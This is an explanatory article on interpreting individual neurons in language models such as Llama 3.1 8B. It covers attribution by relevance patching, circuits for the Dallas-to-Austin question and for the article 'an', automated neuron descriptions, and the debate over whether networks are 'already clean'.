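Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, 14,336 in each of its 32 layers, and each has a separate activation at every position in the text. Ablating them one at a time would take a run for each. Relevance patching (RelP) estimates all their contributions in a single backward pass. It leaves the model's activations on the prompt unchanged but treats the nonlinear parts as fixed multipliers when calculating how each activation affects the output.

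For example, Llama's neurons use the function SiLU(x) = x·σ(x), where σ is the logistic function. At x = 2, σ is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The ordinary gradient there is 1.09, so multiplying it by x attributes 2.18 to the input, more than the whole output. RelP holds the 0.88 fixed and attributes 1.76 to the input. It also holds fixed the attention weights and the factor by which the model rescales the residual stream.

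Gated neurons need one more rule because they multiply two weighted sums. If the sums are 3 and 2, the product is 6. The gradient for each sum is the other sum, so each gets a credit of 3 × 2 = 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves both credits so that they add up to the product, 6. Without this half rule, credit would double each time it passed through a feed-forward layer, and a path through five layers would get 32 times the credit it should.

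With these rules, the credits across the residual stream add up to the explained score at every layer, as long as the layers have no biases, which is true of Llama's.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) developed the method at the same time as Arora's group. It compared the method's estimates with the real effects of copying activations between prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Mary". For the outputs of feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large, RelP's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the real effects, compared with 0.006 for estimates from ordinary gradients. RelP also did better in the seven other models tested.

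Because RelP holds the attention weights fixed, it doesn't measure a neuron's effect on where an attention head attends. One neuron in the quotation-mark circuit that Gao and colleagues found has such an effect, which RelP would miss. RelP could also miss a neuron that helps Llama attend to the word "Dallas" in the question.

### Measuring before the outgoing weights

Earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features had measured the output of each feed-forward layer, after the outgoing weights had combined the neurons' activations. Arora and colleagues measured the activations before this step, and their circuits were about 100 times smaller.

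Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Multiplying the activation by the weights turns one number into four (1, −1, 1 and 1), so anyone who selects entries of the output one at a time has to keep all four to capture the neuron's effect. A layer's output in Llama has 4,096 entries, and every neuron in the layer can affect each of them.

Arora and colleagues attributed the difference to the activations having a privileged basis, which the layer's output lacks. They also found that contributions varied more among neurons and had more extreme values, so a few of the largest accounted for more of the total.

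### Choosing between "has" and "have"

To test the method, they used a standard set of sentences in which the verb must agree with its subject. After "The secretaries near the cars", for instance, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The score m is the logit of the right form minus the logit of the wrong one. The researchers ranked neurons by their contributions on 300 pairs of sentences, kept those at the top, and set the others to their average activations on 40 new pairs. They then calculated two measures:

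faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m₀) / (m of the whole model − m₀)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m₀) / (m of the whole model − m₀)

Here m₀ is the score with every neuron at its average. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. For example, when m₀ is 0 and the whole model scores 4, a circuit that scores 3.8 alone has a faithfulness of 3.8/4 = 0.95. If the rest of the model scores 0.4 without the circuit, completeness is 0.4/4 = 0.1.

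The second measure detects duplicates. If either of two neurons is enough to produce the right verb, a circuit with just one of them has a faithfulness of 1. But removing that circuit changes nothing, so its completeness is also 1.

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect values on both measures, counting a neuron separately at each position in the text. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller. With integrated gradients, using ten backward passes, neurons still did somewhat worse than features.

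Many of the selected neurons had plausible roles. Those at the subject and the word after it were mostly in the middle layers and responded to grammatical number. One of them was active on plural nouns in several languages. Those just before the verb were mostly in the last layers and responded to the verb's number.

If the averages come from similar sentences, they retain whatever those sentences share, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The 200-neuron circuit then explains why the model chooses one form of a verb over another, but not why it predicts a verb at all. The circuit was much less compact when the researchers selected connections instead of neurons. They needed about 100,000 connections among 1,000 neurons to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

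### Six groups of neurons

For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues used the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and a set of 50 similar questions. They traced contributions to the sum of the five highest logits and kept every neuron responsible for at least 0.5% of it. After they left out 12 neurons that turned up in every task, 257 remained for the Dallas question. They picked 23 of these by hand because their descriptions seemed especially meaningful, and these fell into six groups that matched those of Lindsey and colleagues.

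| Group | Neurons | Layers | Examples of descriptions | Top answer changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3–20 | Washington, D.C. | Yes |
| State | 6 | 0–21 | Statehood | No |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | – | Yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17–23 | State capitals | Yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30–31 | Words ending in "un" | Yes |

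The last column shows the result of steering, or multiplying a group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. This is the best evidence for the intermediate step, because suppressing Texas should not have had this effect if the model had relied only on a direct link from Dallas to Austin. Steering the other effective groups also changed the output in ways that fitted their names. However, the researchers showed selected multipliers for each group, and a multiplier of −4 may produce activations that never occur in normal use.

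Steering the "state" group did not change the top answer, although its neurons had passed the threshold for contributions. This may be because the researchers traced the sum of five logits, so neurons that raise all five equally also counted as contributors. Or the word "state" may hardly affect the answer, since "capital" and "Dallas" already suggest Austin. In either case, the group's large contribution and fitting description were not enough to show that it determined the answer.

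The researchers also studied neuron 8079 in layer 23, which belongs to the "say a capital" group and has the description 'the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals'. They multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions. In most of the questions, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from Austin to Texas. So the model has the state available as a possible answer, and this neuron helps to favour the capital over it. But the experiment doesn't show that the model used the state to find the capital, because it could have retrieved both separately. Steering the "Texas" group gives better evidence on that question.

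### How a machine describes a neuron

The researchers relied on descriptions written by a language model. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 reads passages marked with a neuron's activations and proposes a description. A model then predicts the neuron's activations from the description alone, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Scores averaged only 0.151 and, according to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, dropped sharply for larger models.

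Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, improved the method and described every neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, for about $21,000. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Search chats and web pages for the passages that activate the neuron most strongly. Do this separately for positive and negative activations, since a gated neuron can have both.
2. Highlight the most active words and have a language model propose 25 descriptions.
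3. Have a second model, trained for this task, predict activations from each description on 20 strongly activating passages and 5 random ones.
4. Keep the description with the highest correlation.

On 100 neurons, these descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for those written by a human expert. This is a good result, but 0.61 is a modest correlation. Suppose a neuron is active on one of every four tokens, and its description predicts activity on that token and one other. The correlation is then 0.58, even though half of the predicted activity is wrong.

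Choi and colleagues note that earlier automated descriptions were often imprecise, citing a 2023 paper by Huang, Geiger and colleagues, *Rigorously assessing natural language explanations of neurons*. An imprecise description covers many inputs on which the neuron is inactive. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL and found high error rates even among the most confident ones, and little or no evidence that the neurons affected the output as the descriptions implied. These results concern an older model and method, so they don't give an error rate for the descriptions of Llama's neurons.

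The newer descriptions are based mainly on a neuron's strongest activations, but Choi and colleagues observed that neurons that contribute heavily to an answer often have activations outside that range. A description can therefore fit the passages used to write it and still be wrong about what the neuron does on the Dallas question.

Arora and colleagues encountered this problem when they traced addition. One neuron contributed almost only when the sum ended in 7, but its description concerns years in discussions of US presidents and history. Another, for sums ending in 1, is described as responding to the word "and" before lists. Someone choosing neurons for the addition circuit by their descriptions would probably have discarded both. The same could be true of some of the 234 neurons left out of the Texas circuit.

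### Grouping and describing without a person

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, removes most of the manual work. It gives each group of neurons two descriptions, one of the words in the prompt that activate it and one of the answers it makes more or less likely. Descriptions based only on strong activations leave out the effect on the answer, which is what distinguishes "Texas" from "say Austin".

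ADAG also groups the neurons automatically, though a person has to choose the number of groups, which was 64 for the questions about capitals. It compares every pair of neurons by the words that drive them and by their effects on the top answers, and treats them as similar only if both match. If "Dallas" drives two neurons, but one raises "Austin" and the other lowers it, ADAG gives them no similarity, and they tend to fall in different groups.

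The team tested the descriptions on eight groups that people had assembled for the Dallas question. Human and machine descriptions of what drives a group scored almost the same on average (0.78 and 0.77). Machine descriptions of a group's effect on the answer scored higher than human ones (0.81 compared with 0.65), but the machine's score was the best of 20 attempts, which gave it an advantage.

Setting whole groups to zero then showed which ones mattered. With the model intact, "Austin" had a probability of 96.5%.

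| Group set to zero | Most likely answers to the Dallas question |
|---|---|
| Capital city first token | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
| Dallas Texas | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
| Capital city initiation | Austin 87.9%, Texas 9.3% |
| Hawaii Hilo | Austin 96.5%, Texas 1.6% |
| Not southern capitals | Austin 98.4%, Texas 1.2% |

Of the 25 groups tested on this question, "capital city first token" was the only one whose removal changed the top answer. Removing it also changed the answer to another question from "Sacramento" to "California", so its role was consistent.

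Another group helped to explain why the model tended to give "Georgia" on a question whose answer was Atlanta. Removing this group, named "state name bias", made "Atlanta" the most likely answer, at 43.6% compared with 34.0% for "Georgia". None of the other groups had this effect when removed.

### How far the evidence for Texas goes

Arora and colleagues hand-picked fewer than one in ten of the traced neurons, already knowing which steps Lindsey and colleagues had reported. This weakens the claim that the six groups describe the whole circuit. Some of the 257 descriptions might fit "state" or "capital" by chance, particularly when the question contains both words, so matching the earlier categories is weak evidence on its own.

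Steering provides evidence that doesn't depend on the labels being right, since neuron 8079 switches answers even if its description is wrong. Most of the automatically formed groups had little effect when tested, which makes it less likely that almost any group of traced neurons would have changed the answer. The comparison with the earlier study is imperfect because ADAG set activations to zero, while that study also reversed and amplified them.

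The labels matter more for the claim that the middle step represents Texas in particular. The "Dallas" group has two neurons, one described mainly in terms of Houston and the other in terms of various places in Texas. These neurons could as easily belong to a "Texas" group, in which case the model may begin to represent the state while reading the city's name. The automatic method also made no separate group for Texas on this question, only a combined "Dallas Texas" group. Austin remained the most likely answer after that group was removed, so other neurons or attention heads must carry some of the same information.

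It is also unclear how much of the model's answer the 23 neurons account for. The researchers measured faithfulness and completeness for the verb circuits, but they tested the Texas circuit by steering groups of its neurons. Keeping only the 23 neurons active would show whether they are enough to produce the answer. To test the Texas neurons more directly, one could replace their activations with those of the corresponding neurons for California and see whether the answer becomes Sacramento.

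## Six neurons that make the word after "an" begin with a vowel

Arora and colleagues started from a question about Dallas and looked for the neurons that produced the answer. That approach only finds the steps of tasks that somebody has thought to test. Shilov and colleagues instead searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that matter together on ordinary text, then worked out what each group did. They found thousands of these groups, which they call neuron communities, including one of six neurons that makes the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel.

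### Searching without choosing a behaviour

The search has four steps:

1. Take ten million passages, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and pages about mathematics. For each one, find the model's most likely next token and score every neuron by its activation times the gradient of that token's log probability, ignoring the sign. Keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.
2. Build a graph in which a link joins two neurons if they appear on these lists together much more often than chance would predict.
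3. Use a standard algorithm to divide the graph into communities, which are groups of neurons with strong links to one another. Repeat this at six settings, from coarse to fine, and keep groups of up to 128 neurons.
4. Test the groups by ablation on another ten million passages.

Step 2 compares the count with chance because neurons that are often on the lists will often appear together even if they are unrelated. Suppose one neuron is on the list for 1% of passages and another for 2%. If they were unrelated, they would appear together on about 2,000 of the ten million passages, with a standard deviation of about 45. If they appear together on 2,500, the count is about 11 standard deviations above chance, which passes the researchers' threshold of 8.

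Seventeen neurons were among the most important on more than 20% of passages. Shilov and colleagues removed these "always on" neurons from the groups, since they aren't specific to any one behaviour.

### Three tests for a group

The tests need a measure of how much an ablation changes the model's prediction. Shilov and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the intact model's probability p for each possible next token with the altered model's probability q:

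D = sum of p × ln(p/q) over all tokens

Suppose only two words are possible, and the intact model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If an ablation changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.04. If it swaps them, to 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9) ≈ 1.76. The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical, and it has no upper limit.

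A group explains part of a prediction if it passes three tests within the same set of layers:

- Necessity: setting the group's neurons to zero gives a divergence of at least 0.7.
- Sufficiency: setting all the other neurons in those layers to zero, except the always-on ones, gives a divergence of at most 0.2.
- Layer necessity: setting every neuron in those layers to zero, except the always-on ones, gives a divergence of at least 0.7.

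If the intact model were certain of one word, a divergence of 0.7 would mean that the word's probability had fallen to about 50%, and a divergence of 0.2 that it had fallen to about 82%. The last test is included because sufficiency is easy to achieve in layers that hardly affect the prediction. In those layers, the prediction would stay about the same whichever group of neurons one kept, even if one kept none.

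### What the six neurons do

The full "an" group passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, and 99.7% of these ended in the article "an". To find out how often the group matters after "an", Shilov and colleagues also sampled 8,000 prompts that ended in "an", whether or not the group had passed the tests on them. They tested six of the group's neurons, one in each of layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, which contain 86,016 neurons in total.

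| Intervention in the six layers | Median divergence | Average change in the top word's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Remove everything except four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

Removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. Removing the six neurons in the group worsened predictions more than removing almost all the neurons in their layers, so some of the other neurons apparently make the predictions even worse once the six are gone.

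One of the prompts was "Diagnostic services play an". The intact model's top answer was "essential", with a probability of 0.75. Without the six neurons, it was "crucial", which fits the meaning but not the article. The neurons therefore seem to make the next word begin with a vowel, while other parts of the model supply the meaning. Beginning with a vowel is an intermediate concept that favours a large set of outputs, as the range detectors in arithmetic do.

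The figures don't show that six neurons are enough to complete the sentence, because all the attention components and the other 26 feed-forward layers stayed intact, as did the neurons at earlier positions in the text. The group hardly mattered for a few prompts. After "to give you an", for instance, the familiar expression already points to "example".

### Redundant voting

Shilov and colleagues then took 100 prompts on which the six neurons had passed the tests and tried all 64 combinations of keeping and removing those neurons. They kept the rest of the six layers off, except for the always-on neurons.

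| Members kept | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 alone | 0.68 |
| Layers 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

Keeping only the layer 14 neuron reduces the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68, the largest reduction from any one of the six, but removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. A researcher who ablated one neuron at a time would have concluded that none of the six mattered on these prompts. Shilov and colleagues call this pattern redundant voting, meaning that the neurons contribute unequally to the same behaviour but can partly replace one another.

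An invented example shows how neurons can all contribute without any one of them being necessary. Suppose that without the group, the logit for a vowel word is 4 lower than for a consonant word, and that each of six neurons adds 2 to the difference. With all six, the difference is 8 and the vowel word gets a probability of 0.9997. With five, the difference is 6 and the probability is still 0.998. With two, the probability falls to 0.5, and with none it is 0.02. Each neuron always adds 2, but removing one or two of the six barely changes the probability because the softmax saturates. The real neurons may also be redundant in other ways, for example by writing to the same direction in successive layers, and the ablations don't distinguish these possibilities.

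Other groups are less redundant. One group of seven neurons, in four layers between 23 and 27, helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text. In a passage about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", the intact model repeated "Delta" with near certainty, but without the group it predicted "location". Ablating units one at a time would be enough to find one member of this group, neuron 6134 in layer 23, because removing it alone raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. If the intact model were certain of the name, a divergence of 7.37 would mean that the name's probability had fallen below 0.1%.

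### How much of the model's behaviour the groups explain

On 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one group passed all three tests in at least one layer. A single group explained at least four layers together for 8.7% of prompts, and at least twelve for 3.3%. Even when groups were limited to 16 neurons, they covered 6.7% of prompts.

Some groups would pass by luck, so Shilov and colleagues also tested groups with shuffled members. The shuffling kept each group's size and layers and each neuron's overall frequency. In a separate experiment that used one million prompts for the search, the shuffled groups covered 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. Groups found by ranking neurons on activation alone covered 2.7%, no better than the shuffled groups. Activation was also a poor guide to which units mattered in image networks.

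A language model sorted the 5,281 groups from one of the six settings into kinds, using the predictions before and after ablation.

| Kind | Example | Share of groups | Share of explained prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | "each other" | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Suppressing a word | "fraction" | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | Closing a parenthesis | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Topic | Football vocabulary | 9.0% | 3.0% |
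| Completing a word | "arch" to "archives" | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | Multiplication | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | "is" or "are" after "there" | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Other | – | 5.3% | 2.5% |

Grammar groups are few but apply to many texts. Neurons in the suppression groups make a particular next word less likely. For example, after "we could conceivably give", removing two neurons in layer 29 raised the probability of "fractions" from 0.21 to 0.74. The researchers warn that the groups' labels may be inaccurate or too broad, but the coverage figures don't depend on the labels.

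The remaining 90% of prompts may involve computations spread over many neurons, or the search may have missed the groups. The search measured neurons only at the last position of each prompt, so it would miss a group in which some neurons respond to the numbers in "2+5=" and others add them at the equals sign. At each setting, it also assigned every neuron to only one group, although a neuron could belong to several. Frequent behaviours are easier to find, which may partly explain why so many of the groups complete stock phrases.

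### The claim that networks are already clean

The researchers on this study all work at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, and their search was partly a response to a broader claim by their colleague Cammarata. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that most neurons are understandable as they are, so researchers can study them directly instead of first training a sparse autoencoder. Cammarata had co-written *Zoom In*, the study of InceptionV1 that helped persuade the field otherwise.

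Cammarata now thinks that study misread its main examples. It had described a car feature that spread into several dog neurons, apparently to save units through superposition. He says that no later unit reads the combination back out, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. For the neuron that responds to cats and to the fronts of cars, the original visualisations had shown no shape common to everything that excited it. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on newsroomamerica.com, he now attributes its responses to a V shape that cats and car fronts share.

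Cammarata's strongest evidence from image networks is a retraining experiment. The last layer of the original InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons. He retrained the network with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. If a shortage of units had forced the original network to mix unrelated concepts, it should have done the same to the new version. This is good evidence about one image network, but a language model may have many more concepts to store per neuron.

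In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. He estimates that about 90% of these sides have one main function, another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He attributes many apparent mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's meaning grows by small steps during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

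The meanings in one neuron should be related, whereas in superposition they share a neuron because they rarely occur at the same time. But almost any two things can be related through enough steps, so a judge who expects a connection will often find one. The same judge should therefore also try to connect responses taken from different neurons. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what one counts as a single thing. For example, one neuron's strong activations concern the Titanic, but its weak ones extend to other voyages and to steam engines.

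*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. The team also grouped each neuron's strong activations into roles, based on which earlier neurons caused them and which later neurons used them. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest, though the team accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

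They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is fairly easy with random text, and most of the passages flagged for a rarely active neuron would still be false alarms, as with the butterfly unit. In a more demanding test, they replaced the neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. Earlier tests of descriptions rarely checked whether a description was good enough to preserve the neuron's effect on the model.

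### The case against

The finding that most activations can be removed comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. The share of neurons kept fell as models grew, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The number also rose with size in the three other families of dense (not mixture-of-experts) models.

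The same reply points out that Tigges and colleagues left untouched an expert in their model that is active on every token. If that expert's neurons are counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. These results show how long a complete explanation of one prediction could be, not that neurons lack clear meanings. A person can check the roles of the six "an" neurons, but would need some way to organise 286,000 neurons even if each one were labelled.

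Whether a neuron has one meaning can also depend on whether one looks at its causes or its effects. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes "John" in two contexts that have little in common, when the text calls for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it calls for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated description, based on what activates it, doesn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons mostly represent related concepts. That supports Goodfire's view of single neurons and suggests that redundancy is not limited to grammar.

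Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, the connections between neurons might not. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) take the more usual view that neurons are polysemantic, but their argument about weights doesn't depend on it. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than there are components using it, so two components that never work together can have a large weight between them just because their directions overlap. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects this kind of compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because using it everywhere would create too much interference. If that is right, researchers could read most neurons' meanings directly but would still need activations and ablations to learn which connections matter.

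Other critics doubt how much understanding readable neurons provide. According to the newsroomamerica.com report, Chris Potts of Stanford, who co-wrote the study that found high error rates in GPT-4's neuron descriptions, called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda, who led the study of waves in modular addition, thinks the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely. These objections are partly compatible with Cammarata's figures, since someone could label 90% of a model's neurons and still not know how they produce most of its answers.

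How useful the labels are also depends on the task. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that the range of prompts used to study neurons matters a great deal when the aim is to catch unexpected behaviour, because a description based on ordinary text may not cover what a neuron does in an unusual situation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were more useful for changing a model's behaviour, where they worked about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that others had deliberately hidden in models.
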